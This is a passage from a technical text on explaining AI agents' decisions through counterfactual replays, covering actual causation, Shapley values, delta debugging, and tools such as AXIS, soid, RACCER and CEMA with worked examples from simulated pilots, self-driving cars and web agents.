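Finding one sufficient set can take few runs and needs only a small change to Debrief's loop. The experimenter leaves a factor out if the decision stays the same without it, instead of putting every factor back after testing it. When *E* is removed first, the pilot still attacks, so *E* stays out. With *R* also removed, the pilot holds fire, so *R* goes back. Removing *C* stops the attack, so *C* goes back too. The result after three runs is {*C*, *R*}, whereas removing each factor separately would have identified only *C*. Starting with *R* would have given {*C*, *E*}.

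When most factors are irrelevant, removing them in large groups is quicker. The software researcher Andreas Zeller developed *delta debugging*, a procedure that shrinks an input that crashes a program to the part that causes the crash. It tries large pieces first, then smaller ones if that fails. For an input of *n* elements, Zeller gives the number of tests as log₂ *n* in the best case and *n*² + 3*n* in the worst. For 20 factors, that is between about 4 and 460. When the procedure finishes, removing any single remaining element prevents the crash. To apply the procedure to an agent, each test checks whether the agent still makes the recorded decision instead of whether a program still crashes.

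A single pass through the factors is reliable only if adding a factor never undoes a decision, a property called *monotonicity*. Image classifiers do not have it. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a classifier labels a small patch of a photograph a ladybug. With a few more pixels, the label changes to a young newt, and with the whole photograph it changes back to a ladybug. A pilot's decisions would not be monotonic either if a friendly aircraft in the line of fire could stop an attack. Contact and identification would then be sufficient on their own, but not always when other factors were added. Kelly and Chockler therefore also define a stricter kind of sufficient set, which has to preserve the decision whatever else is visible.

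They prove that all these kinds of set are hard to compute exactly, and use a ranking of the pixels to find approximate ones. Their program goes down the ranking, adding each pixel to a blank image and deleting it from the original, until the first image gets the right label and the second does not. On one network this took about six seconds per image. The sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image across three networks. When they removed the complete set from a picture of a washbasin, the network labelled what was left a toilet seat, which shows fairly precisely what the missing pixels had contributed to the original label.

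### What counts as an actual cause

Lawyers know the single-removal test as the "but-for" test: but for the driver's carelessness, the accident would not have happened. Philosophers have long known that it fails when there are redundant causes, and Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an influential repair in 2001. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. The definition describes a situation by variables, some of which depend on others, and lets an experimenter set any of them from outside. Applied to an agent's decision *a*, it has three conditions. *X* = *x*, where *X* is one variable or several, is an *actual cause* of *a* if:

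> 1. *X* had the value *x*, and the agent decided *a*.
> 2. For some other value *x*′ and some set *W* of other variables, setting *X* to *x*′ while holding *W* at its actual values leads to a decision other than *a*.
> 3. No smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions.

If *W* is empty and *X* is a single variable, this is Debrief's test. If the factors lead directly to the decision and do not influence one another, holding some of them fixed makes no difference, and the actual causes are the minimal necessary sets. For the imaginary pilot, contact is a cause by itself. The two identifications together are a cause, and each is what Halpern calls *part of a cause*.

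Under the earlier versions of the definition, each identification would have counted as a cause, because the experimenter could set the other variables to values they did not actually have. Removing the E2C's report makes the electronic identification critical, which was enough to make it a cause. Halpern sees advantages in both the older versions and the 2015 version. If either lightning or an arsonist's match alone would have started a forest fire, most people would call both causes, which fits the older versions. The 2015 version distinguishes that fire from one that needed both.

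The freedom allowed by the older versions also produces some odd causes. In one example, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway. The older versions make the antidote a cause of the victim's survival, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. Under the 2015 version, the antidote is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's decision. An explanation of a pilot's attack would have the same problem if it listed every precaution against things that never happened.

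Holding variables fixed becomes important when one cause cuts off another. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Removing Suzy's throw changes nothing, because Billy's rock then hits the bottle. The analysis adds variables for whether each rock hits:

Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws. Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

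If the experimenter removes Suzy's throw and holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw instead does not save the bottle, because Suzy's rock still shatters it whichever facts the experimenter holds fixed, so Billy's throw is not a cause. Removing both throws also saves the bottle, but the pair is not minimal because Suzy's throw is a cause by itself.

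A pilot could easily behave like this. Suppose it uses its electronic equipment to identify a bogey only when the E2C has sent no report. In the recorded mission the report arrived, so the pilot never made the electronic check. If Debrief removes the report, the pilot makes the check, identifies the bogey and fires anyway. To show that the report caused the attack, the experimenter has to remove it and also stop the pilot from making the check. Debrief needs the same ability to block an intermediate conclusion when a pilot restores a deleted belief. The experimenter can't block intermediate conclusions in an agent that exposes only its inputs and its final decision.

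The answer also depends on which variables the analysis includes. Halpern considers the forest fire where either the lightning or the match would have been enough. He shows that the lightning and the match each go from being part of a cause to being a cause when the analysis adds variables for whether the fire started from the lightning alone, the match alone or both. He defends this by arguing that someone who includes those variables cares how the fire started. For an agent, the developer's choice of what to record can therefore change what counts as a cause, even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Halpern also says that he knows of no convincing argument that any definition of actual cause is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

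### Dividing the credit

A list of causes does not rank them, so Chockler and Halpern proposed a *degree of responsibility* in *Responsibility and Blame*. In their election example, a person who votes for the winner of an 11–0 election is less responsible for the result than one who votes for the winner of a 6–5 election. The degree is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the vote becomes critical. In the 6–5 election no other vote has to change, so the degree is 1, while in the 11–0 election five others have to change first, so it is 1/6. For a 1001–0 vote, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives 1/501.

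For the imaginary pilot, radar contact has a degree of 1. Each identification has a degree of 1/2, because it becomes critical once the other is removed. The degrees add up to 2 rather than 1, so they are not shares of a whole.

The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, does give shares. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group earns among its members. Let *N* be the set of *n* factors. For any subset *S*, let *v*(*S*) be 1 if the agent makes the recorded decision with only the factors in *S* present, and 0 if it does not. As long as the agent does not make the decision with every factor removed, the share of factor *i* is:

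> φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ], summed over every subset *S* of *N* that does not contain *i*

The second bracket is the difference that factor *i* makes when it joins *S*. The first bracket is a weight, and it has a simple meaning. Imagine removing all the factors and putting them back one at a time in random order. The weight is the probability that the factors in *S* are exactly the ones already back when *i* returns. For a decision that adding factors never undoes, the Shapley value is therefore the fraction of orders in which *i* is the factor that brings the decision about. The imaginary pilot has six possible orders:

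| Order of return | Factor that brings about the attack |
|---|---|
| *C*, *E*, *R* | *E* |
| *C*, *R*, *E* | *R* |
| *E*, *C*, *R* | *C* |
| *E*, *R*, *C* | *C* |
| *R*, *C*, *E* | *C* |
| *R*, *E*, *C* | *C* |

Radar contact gets 4/6, or 2/3, and each identification gets 1/6. Unlike single removal, this gives the redundant identifications some credit.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko list four properties of this formula. The shares add up to the total. Two factors that always make the same difference get equal shares. A factor that never makes a difference gets nothing. If two games are added, each factor's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the two. Shapley proved that no other division has all four properties.

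Even with those properties, the shares can be hard to interpret. In the first table's pilot example, the identification that returns second brings about the decision if the pilot needs both, and the one that returns first does if the pilot needs only one. Each identification gets 1/2 in both cases, so a user cannot tell from the shares whether losing one would have changed the decision. Degrees of responsibility do show this, because they are 1 each when the pilot needs both and 1/2 each when it needs only one.

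One of Halpern's examples makes the same point with quantities. Company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. The result depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill them:

| Amount that kills the fish | Actual cause (2015 definition) | Shapley shares of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B, each separately | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 80 kg | A only | 1 and 0 |
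| 50 kg | A and B, jointly | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The Shapley shares, which are not part of Halpern's example, are the same in the 120 kg and 50 kg cases. In the 80 kg case, B's share is zero, and B also contributed nothing under Halpern's definition. Halpern notes that the law would typically still hold B partly responsible.

If a decision is monotonic, Shapley values also cannot show which of the critical factors found by single removal mattered most. Each of these factors gets the same share, because the decision fails without any one of them. The shares can only compare critical factors with redundant ones.

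The numbers change if the experimenter replaces a factor instead of removing it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko average over all the values that a missing factor could have taken, treating them as equally likely. If neither value in "1 OR 1" is known, the result is 1 in three of the four possible cases, so its probability is 3/4. Knowing both values raises the probability to 1, and each value gets half of the increase, or 1/8. For "1 AND 1", the probability starts at 1/4, so each value gets 3/8.

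Their method also yields an *interaction* term, which is what two factors contribute together beyond the sum of their separate contributions. In "1 OR 1", knowing either value contributes 1/4 and knowing both still contributes only 1/4, so the interaction is −1/4. For "1 AND 1" it is +1/4. A negative interaction means that the factors are substitutes, and a positive one means that they are complements. Reporting the interaction alongside the shares would restore this distinction, which the shares alone lose.

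### The price in replays

These methods differ enormously in cost. The figures below assume that the agent always decides the same way in the same situation, and that each factor is either present or removed:

| Method | What it finds | Replays for *n* factors | For 20 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each factor separately | Factors critical by themselves | *n* | 20 |
| Remove factors and leave out those not needed | One minimal sufficient set, if the decision is monotonic | *n* | 20 |
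| Delta debugging | One sufficient set that cannot lose any single factor | log₂ *n* to *n*² + 3*n* | about 4 to 460 |
| Remove every factor and every pair | Also pairs that are critical together | *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 210 |
| Try every combination | All minimal sets and exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ − 1 | 1,048,575 |

Even trying every combination does not settle cases like Suzy's and Billy's, because the experimenter may also have to hold intermediate conclusions fixed. If the pilot draws ten such conclusions, there are 1,024 ways to choose which to hold, and testing a single factor could require trying them all. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is an actual cause is NP-complete, which is still easier than under the earlier versions of the definition.

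Shapley values can be estimated by sampling. Štrumbelj and Kononenko pick a random order of the factors and random values for the missing ones, run the classifier with and without the factor in question, and average the differences over many samples. In the worst case, getting 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value takes about 65,000 samples per factor. Each sample takes two runs, so 20 factors would need 2.6 million runs, which is more than trying every combination. With larger numbers of factors, sampling takes fewer runs than trying every combination, because the samples needed per factor do not grow with the number of factors. In their experiments, about 1,000 samples per factor gave fairly small errors.

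Shapley estimates are quick to compute for small classifiers. For a language-model agent, taking 1,000 samples for each of 20 factors, at two calls per sample, requires 40,000 calls. Chawla and Koul measured about three seconds per call to a small model, so making the calls one after another would take about 33 hours. Researchers also use Shapley estimates to divide credit among the steps of an agent's run, and the same arithmetic applies there.

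An investigator who has the agent's code can sometimes avoid replaying each variant separately. The tool soid, by Judson and colleagues, translates a program into logical formulas and gives them to an automatic solver. One query can cover a range of variants, such as every position of another car between two points. The investigator can ask whether the agent would make a given decision in at least one of them (a "might" question) or in all of them (a "would" question).

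In one example, a self-driving car enters an intersection without the right of way and hits a car that was signalling a right turn but went straight on. The self-driving car may have been reasonable, impatient or designed to cause crashes. Two questions distinguish these possibilities. Could a different signal from the other car have led the self-driving car to stay where it was? And if the self-driving car had arrived first, and the other car had not been signalling, would it have waited, perhaps to lure the other car in front of it? A reasonable car could have stayed in the first case but would not have waited in the second. An impatient car would have done neither, and a car designed to cause crashes would have waited only in the second case. The second question changes two facts at once, so an investigator who changed one at a time would never have asked it. Answering such questions with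 a solver takes far more computation than ordinary testing, which limits the size of the programs it can handle.

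## Choosing which variants to try

Debrief makes all its variants by removing attributes from the pilot's state. An experimenter can also replace a value, take another vehicle out of the world, force the agent to act differently, or search for the smallest change that alters the decision. These changes answer different questions, and any of them can produce a situation that could never occur:

| Change | Question it answers | How the situation can become impossible |
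|---|---|---|
| Delete a factor | Did the decision depend on knowing this? | Other facts still refer to the missing one, such as a missile selected for a target that does not exist |
| Replace a value | What would the agent have done if this had been different? | The new value contradicts other facts, such as a friendly aircraft that the E2C has reported as hostile |
| Remove another agent | Did the agent act because of that vehicle? | Other vehicles are still waiting for one that is no longer there |
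| Force a different action | What would have followed from the other choice? | The action is not available, such as a turn where there is no road |
| Search for the smallest change that alters the decision | How close was the agent to deciding otherwise? | The search combines values that never occur together |

Deleting a value can give the opposite result from replacing it. For example, a pilot might have a rule to fire at any aircraft it does not know to be friendly. If the experimenter deletes an aircraft's "hostile" label, the pilot no longer knows the aircraft's intentions, so it still fires. If the experimenter changes the label to "friendly", the pilot holds fire. The experimenter can use deletion to test what the pilot would do if it knew less, and replacement to test what it would do if it believed something else.

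Forcing an action can show what the agent gained or avoided by choosing as it did, but not what the decision depended on, because the forced action bypasses the decision process.

### Letting a language model choose

Somebody has to pick a few variants out of a very large number, and a language model can do this. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, describe AXIS, a system in which a language model questions a driving simulator to find out why a self-driving car acted as it did. The model has four queries:

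- ADD puts in a vehicle with a given starting point and destination.
- REMOVE takes a vehicle out from the start of the simulation.
- WHATIF makes a vehicle carry out chosen manoeuvres from a chosen time.
- WHAT looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time.

ADD can test whether a decision depended on something being absent. To check whether a car pulled out because the road was empty, the model can put another car on the road.

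AXIS begins by converting the recorded drive into text, with positions, speeds and named manoeuvres such as "give way". It then repeats four steps:

1. The model sends one query, or replies DONE if it needs no more information.
2. The simulator goes to the time in the query, makes the change and runs on to the end. The vehicles' usual driving programs control everything that the query leaves alone.
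3. AXIS converts the result into text, including scores for journey time and smoothness.
4. The model writes a provisional explanation.

After at most ten rounds, the model writes a final explanation from the whole exchange. Most of the five models tested stopped early, after about five rounds on average.

In one scenario, vehicle 0, the car to be explained, is driving in the right-hand lane towards a junction. Vehicle 1 cuts in from the left and brakes hard to turn right, while vehicle 2 waits at the junction. Vehicle 0 moves into the left lane, and the user asks why. DeepSeek-V3 reported two tests. In the first, vehicle 0 had to stay in its lane, and it slowed considerably because of vehicle 1. In the second, vehicle 1 did not merge, and vehicle 0 drove on smoothly without changing lanes. DeepSeek-R1 also tried removing vehicle 1, and again vehicle 0 had no need to change lanes.

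Preventing the merge is the most informative of these tests because it shows that the lane change depended on what vehicle 1 did, not just on its presence. Keeping vehicle 0 in its lane shows what the lane change achieved. DeepSeek-R1 concluded that vehicle 0 had moved "exclusively" to avoid vehicle 1, but the two tests it cited don't support that conclusion because neither changed anything about vehicle 2.

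REMOVE can mislead when the car never saw the removed vehicle. In another scenario, a building hides vehicle 2 from vehicle 0. Vehicle 1 stops to let vehicle 2 pass, and vehicle 0 also stops because it infers that something must be coming. If the model removed vehicle 2, vehicle 1 would presumably drive on and vehicle 0 might do the same. Vehicle 2 would then look like vehicle 0's reason for stopping, even though vehicle 0 was responding to vehicle 1's behaviour. A better test would leave vehicle 2 in place and use WHATIF to keep vehicle 1 moving.

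Most of the models relied on REMOVE and WHATIF, and the researchers link DeepSeek-V3's low correctness scores to its failure to use them. The models also made the human mistakes of settling on an answer too early, relying too much on their previous drafts and giving too much weight to the latest result. By the seventh round, Llama 3.3-70B would often remove a vehicle unrelated to its earlier queries and base its whole explanation on that run. The explanations got worse, then mostly recovered a round later. Models with up to seven billion parameters could not do the task and only copied text from the prompt into their queries.

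An AXIS explanation can therefore depend on which variants the model happened to try. One precaution would be to remove each of the other vehicles in turn before letting the model choose its own variants. The scenarios had at most five vehicles, so this would take no more than four runs.

### Asking about every variant in a range

The solver-based tool soid covers every variant within the range an investigator specifies. Judson and colleagues tested it on three versions of the self-driving car from the intersection crash. The cars ran the same code but had learned from different rewards. One received a large penalty for crashing, one was rewarded only for speed, and one was rewarded mainly for causing crashes.

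When the researchers first let the other car's turn signal take any of its three settings, only the careful car might have waited. To distinguish the remaining two, they also let the other car's position vary. The impatient car still always moved, while the car trained to crash sometimes waited.

The signal query took about eight seconds and the position query took between two and five minutes. The range contained far too many positions to test one by one, so soid found the 19 routes the program could take through its code and checked each route for all the positions that led to it. It leaves the recorded situation out of the search, so the answer is always about a variant. If it finds that the car might wait, it also returns an example, which the investigator can use to choose the next question.

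The investigator may specify a situation that could not have followed from the moment before. Judson and colleagues compare this to waving a magic wand. They considered requiring variants to resemble the recorded situation but left the choice to the investigator, because a good measure of resemblance would be extremely hard to define for complex programs and social settings.

Impossible variants can be useful. In a second test, a program rated a patient as low risk because it calculated body mass index from pounds and inches instead of kilograms and metres. The researchers asked whether any weight at all would get a high-risk rating, and soid found one in about four seconds. The mistake makes the index about 700 times too small, so this weight was presumably far beyond anything a person could weigh, which would lead an investigator straight to the bug.

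At present soid handles only deterministic programs and does not support deep neural networks. This rules out language-model agents and many other trained policies.

### Generating situations for trained policies

Researchers often look for a similar state in which a trained policy would choose another action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compared four ways of finding such a state, using a simulated bike-sharing scheme modelled on New York's. The policy receives 38 features, including the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each of five stations. It then decides how many bikes to move and between which stations.

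GANterfactual-RL trains on recorded states, grouped by the action the policy took in each. One network learns to turn a state from one group into a state that could belong to another. A second network learns to distinguish these generated states from real ones, which trains the first to make them realistic.

The other three methods are versions of RACCER, which searches the simulator for a state that takes few actions to reach, by a route that the policy is likely to follow and that depends little on luck. Two versions search forward from the state in question. The third, RACCER-Rewind, goes back several steps and tries different actions from there.

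| Method | Time per state | Features changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 0.001 s | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER, tree search | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance, evolutionary search | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind, evolutionary search | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

GANterfactual-RL is so fast because it is trained beforehand, which takes more than half a day, but almost a fifth of the states it generates are impossible. A state counted as plausible if no station held more bikes than its capacity, lent out more than its capacity, or was short of more than its capacity. RACCER's states meet these conditions because the simulator produced them. A state generated by GANterfactual-RL could meet them and still be impossible in some other way.

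Generated images can have more obvious errors. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reproduces a generated frame from the game Ms. Pac-Man. It is meant to show when a policy would move left instead of right, but Ms. Pac-Man herself is missing.

Even a plausible state may not explain much. The tree search changed the fewest features, but that was still about 12 of 38 (31%), and a user cannot tell which of them mattered. An experimenter could treat the 12 differences as factors and use delta debugging to find a few that are enough to change the action, though some of the mixed states tested might be impossible. RACCER's states also lie in the future or in an alternative past, so they show what would have to happen before the policy acted differently, which is not quite the same as showing what its decision depended on.

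### What counts as the smallest change

If a state has only a few factors, the experimenter can search exhaustively for the smallest change. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, define the distance between two states as:

> *d*(*s*, *s*′) = the sum of |*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ| over the numerical factors + the number of other factors that differ

The program tries every state at distance 1 from the original, then every state at distance 2, and so on, so the first states it finds in which the policy acts differently are the closest ones. It can also map the *robustness region*, the connected set of states around the original in which the action stays the same.

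The method was tested on a game in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid takes a passenger from one landmark to another. In one state, the taxi is on the passenger's square and the trained policy picks the passenger up. Moving the taxi one square, or moving the passenger to another landmark, changes the action. The region contains only three states, which differ only in the destination. A good policy should behave this way, because a pickup requires the taxi to be on the passenger's square but does not depend on the destination.

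In another state, the taxi has not yet reached the passenger. The trained policy drives south, and the region contains 125 states. Halfway through training, the policy drove north, away from the passenger, and every one-unit change to the state changed its action. An investigator who saw only the move north would know it was wrong, but not how unstable the policy was in that state.

Only 404 of the game's 500 states can occur in play. The rest include states in which the passenger is already at the destination while the taxi is somewhere else. The search does not exclude these states, so the closest variant it finds may be one that cannot occur.

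The result also depends on the units. Suppose the fighter would hold fire if the bogey were friendly or if it were 5 km farther away. Changing the label always counts as 1, but the extra distance counts as 5 if the record uses kilometres and 0.5 if it uses tens of kilometres. The smallest change is therefore the label when the record uses kilometres and the distance when it uses tens of kilometres, even though the pilot behaves the same way.

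*CounterFlowNet* (2026), which describes a generator of variants for classifiers, makes these trade-offs explicit. It gives each variant a single score:

> score = validity^*a* × closeness^*b* × plausibility^*c* × sparsity^*d*

Validity measures whether the classification changes, and sparsity rewards changing few features. Plausibility compares how densely the training data surround the variant with how densely they surround its neighbours. Each criterion has an exponent between 0 and 1, and setting it to 0 switches that criterion off. Because the scores are multiplied, a variant that does very badly on one criterion cannot make up for it on the others. Someone looking for bugs might reasonably switch plausibility off, but it should stay on for predicting an agent's behaviour in normal use.

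### When the user names a foil

Gajcin and colleagues accepted any state in which the policy chose a different action, because the policy had about 250 actions to choose from (combinations of five sources, five destinations and up to ten bikes). A state in which the policy moves nine bikes instead of ten would therefore count as a success, although hardly anyone would ask about that difference.

A foil specifies which decision the search should look for. In GANterfactual-RL, it determines which group the new state should belong to. Searching for a specific decision may require a variant that is further from the original. In the taxi game, a change of one unit is enough to turn a pickup into a move. But if the user asks "why didn't you drop the passenger off?", the passenger must already be in the taxi and the destination must be the taxi's current square, so a sensible policy would need a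 change of two units.

Some questions in the AXIS tests include a foil, as in "Why did vehicle 0 not go straight instead of changing lanes to the right?" In that scenario, a parked car hidden behind vehicle 1 blocks the left lane. Vehicle 0 sees vehicle 1 move right, infers that something is in the way and follows. The foil suggests two kinds of variant. Forcing vehicle 0 to go straight would show what it avoided by changing lanes. Keeping vehicle 1 in its lane would test whether vehicle 0 would choose to go straight.

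### Clean variants on the open web

An experimenter can change one thing and keep the rest the same in a simulator, but not on a live website. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a web agent that tried to use buttons and search boxes that were not there. At each step, the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received the task, a simplified description of the page and a list of available actions, and was told to choose from the list. After the first step, it also received up to three of its previous steps. The researchers counted any action not on the list as a hallucination. Across 300 runs of up to ten steps each, 32.6% of the 2,071 actions were hallucinations. In one run, the model was looking for a Tesla on a used-car site and tried to type into an unlisted search box when it could have clicked "Shop".

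The researchers wanted to trace the error inside the network by comparing a valid decision with a hallucinated one, so they needed pairs of prompts that differed in only one respect. They took runs in which the first action was valid, removed that action from the list and ran the model again. It hallucinated in only 38% of cases. When they let both runs continue, the model chose the same action at the next step in only 28% of pairs. The pages the two runs had reached also differed considerably, with an average word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means identical vocabulary.

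How much this matters depends on the question. Someone who asks what the agent would have done without a particular button gets a good answer if the agent clicks a different one, even though the runs then diverge. The 38% is a problem for someone who needs the hallucination itself as a foil, and the divergence is a problem for anyone who wants to compare later steps. Methods for constructing comparable runs exist, but Aghzal and colleagues point out that these methods assume a known set of states, which the open web does not have.

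The altered prompts may also have been inconsistent. The researchers describe removing the action from the list, but they don't mention removing it from the page description. The model may have read about a button that the list did not allow it to press. If it chose that button, the choice would have counted as a hallucination even though the button was on the page.

Redundancy complicated another test, in which the researchers added random noise to the model's internal representation of the action list to see whether valid choices depended on it. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element earlier in the run and could recover the choice from its history. To find out what the agent would do without an element, an experimenter would have to remove it from the list, the page description and the history together.

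## Measuring influence when chance and other agents intervene

Debrief runs each variant once, which is enough if the pilot always makes the same decision in the same state. But a language-model agent's choices are partly random, and a self-driving car's next move depends on other drivers whose plans the car can only estimate. A different decision in a single replay may therefore be due to chance rather than the missing factor.

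Suppose an agent that checks financial records alerts a human in 90% of replays of a certain situation, and that 20 factors in the situation have no influence on the alert. If an experimenter removes each factor in turn and replays the situation once each time, an average of two of the 20 replays will end without an alert, and the chance of at least one is 88%. The experimenter would wrongly report the factors removed in those replays as critical. A single replay can also miss a real influence. If removing a factor cuts the probability of an alert from 90% to 50%, a single replay will still end in an alert half the time.

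### Effects as differences in probability

The remedy is to replay both the original situation and the variant many times, and to compare how often the recorded decision occurs:

> effect of factor *i* = P(*D*(*s*) = *a*) − P(*D*(*s*₋ᵢ) = *a*)

For an agent that never varies, this effect is 1 if the factor is critical and 0 if it is not, so Debrief's test is a special case. For other agents, the effect can lie anywhere in between. It can also be negative, which means the factor made the decision less likely and the agent decided that way in spite of it.

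A factor's effect can never be larger than the probability of the decision in the unaltered situation. If the agent alerts a human in only 10% of replays of that situation, no factor can have an effect above 0.1. In that case, much of the explanation is that the agent did something it rarely does, and a list of factors without the 10% figure would be misleading.

Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so the experimenter has to estimate them from a limited number of runs. Let *p̂*₁ be the share of runs with an alert in the original situation, *p̂*₀ the share in the variant, and *n* the number of runs of each. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the effect is:

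> (*p̂*₁ − *p̂*₀) ± 1.96 × √[ *p̂*₁(1 − *p̂*₁)/*n* + *p̂*₀(1 − *p̂*₀)/*n* ]

Intervals calculated this way contain the true effect in about 95% of experiments. Suppose the experimenter removes one sentence from the agent's instructions, and the alert rate falls from 90% to 60%:

| Runs of each version | Alerts with the sentence | Alerts without it | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
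| 10 | 9 | 6 | 0.30 | −0.06 to 0.66 |
| 20 | 18 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| 100 | 90 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.19 to 0.41 |
| 400 | 360 | 240 | 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.36 |

With ten runs of each version, we cannot rule out that the sentence had no effect. With twenty, it seems to have had an effect, but we cannot tell whether that effect was small or large. Halving the width of the interval around the estimated effect takes four times as many runs.

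The formula is unreliable when a decision occurs in all or none of the runs. If the agent sends an alert in 20 out of 20 runs, the formula treats the rate as exactly 100%, although an agent that alerts in 86% of cases would produce the same result in about one of every 20 sets of 20 runs. Testing many factors also produces false alarms. Among 20 factors with no influence, about one will have an interval that excludes zero by chance. A sensible procedure is to screen all the factors with a few runs each, then retest the promising ones with new runs.

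Testing 20 factors with 100 runs each, plus 100 runs of the original, takes 2,100 runs. At three seconds per model call, that is an hour and three-quarters. The methods for redundant factors still work if a probability replaces the yes-or-no result, but every combination of factors needs its own set of runs.

### CEMA: sampling whole futures

In these replays the situation stays fixed and only the agent's own randomness matters. A manoeuvre in traffic is harder to explain, because the reason may lie in what several other vehicles did over several seconds. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CEMA, which goes back to a point before the manoeuvre and simulates many ways the traffic could have developed. Each simulated continuation is called a *rollout*.

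In the main test scenario, much as in the later AXIS tests, a self-driving car changes lanes after vehicle 1 cuts in and slows down to turn right. When a passenger asks why, CEMA answers in five steps:

1. **Roll back.** It restores a moment before the lane change. To find out which vehicles influenced the car, it goes back to the start of the car's previous action, so that neither action has happened yet. To find out what the car gained, it goes back only to just before the lane change.
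2. **Sample.** From there it simulates *K* rollouts. In each one it draws a destination and a path for every other vehicle from the planner's own predictions, and the planner drives the car.
3. **Mark.** It gives a rollout the label 1 if the car changes lanes in it and 0 if not.
4. **Look for outside causes.** It cuts each rollout in two at the moment when the real lane change began, and describes each part by yes-or-no features such as "vehicle 1 decelerates". For each part it fits a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the features. The features with the largest weights become the candidate causes.
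5. **Look for the purpose.** It averages each component of the car's reward, such as journey time or collisions, over the rollouts with a lane change and over those without one. The component with the largest difference becomes the reason for the manoeuvre.

The planner sometimes assigns one path a probability close to 1. Nearly every rollout would then be the same, and there would be nothing to compare. CEMA therefore evens out the probabilities. If a vehicle has *d* possible paths and path *i* has probability *θ*ᵢ, the new probability is (*θ*ᵢ + *α*)/(1 + *dα*). With *α* set to 0.1 and three paths at 98%, 1% and 1%, the unlikely ones rise to about 8% each.

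With *K* = 100, the largest reward difference in the lane-change scenario was in the time to reach the goal. The regression on the earlier part of the rollouts picked out vehicle 1 cutting in at a higher speed, and the one on the later part picked out vehicle 1 slowing down and turning right. CEMA told the passenger that changing lanes would "decrease the time to goal" because vehicle 1 would be slower. If the passenger asks why the car isn't going straight, CEMA compares the rollouts in which the car goes straight with those in which it changes lanes.

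Across four scenarios, the causes CEMA identified agreed with explanations that the planner's developers had written. The developers knew how the planner worked, but some also worked on CEMA, so the check was not independent. Gyevnar and colleagues then added lanes and traffic to the lane-change scenario until it had 20 vehicles and 180 features, most of them irrelevant, and CEMA still ranked the same main causes highest. This is a hard test because, with more features than rollouts, many different sets of weights can predict the labels perfectly. The ranking must therefore depend partly on how the regression software keeps the weights small.

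The researchers tested robustness by varying the number of rollouts and the quality of the predictions. For each *K* from 5 to 100, they drew 50 sets of rollouts and plotted the average weights with bootstrapped 95% intervals (computed by repeatedly resampling the results). The intervals were narrow, and the main causes were visible even with few rollouts. However, a passenger who asks a question gets a single analysis, and the spread of single analyses is about seven times wider than an interval around the average of 50, so the results at *K* = 5 don't establish that five rollouts are enough. To test the effect of prediction quality, the researchers raised *α* in 20 steps from 0 to about 32, where all of a vehicle's paths are almost equally likely. The weights fluctuated but stayed around the same values, so CEMA's ranking does not seem to need accurate predictions of other drivers, at least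 in these short scenes.

### Which cause people would name

CEMA ranks features by how closely they are associated with the manoeuvre, based on a theory of how people explain events. A forest fire needs both lightning and oxygen, yet people say the lightning caused it. Quillien (2020), in *When do we think that X caused Y?*, proposed that people imagine many ways the event could have gone and pick the cause with the largest effect across them. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, further proposed that these alternatives are likely ones that stay close to what actually happened.

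The supplementary information for that paper sets out the general procedure for a cause *C* and an outcome *E*. Sample many imagined worlds, where each background fact keeps its actual value with probability *s* and otherwise gets a random value according to how common each value is. For every world, create a twin in which *C* gets a new random value from outside and everything that depends on *C* changes accordingly. Then calculate:

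> strength of *C* = average of (change in *E* / change in *C*) × *σ*_C / *σ*_E

Here *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much something varies across the imagined worlds.

In one of their examples, Alice wins a game by drawing a green ball from one box, where 10% of the balls are green, and a blue ball from another, where 40% are blue. With *s* = 0.5, she draws green in 55% of the imagined worlds and blue in 70%. Changing the green draw alters the result whenever she has a blue ball, so its average effect is 0.70. The average effect of the blue draw is likewise 0.55. Multiplying each effect by the ratio of the draw's standard deviation to the result's gives strengths of 0.72 for green and 0.52 for blue. Alice needed both balls, so both draws are critical by Debrief's test and get the same Shapley share, but the effect size model rates the less likely draw as the stronger cause.

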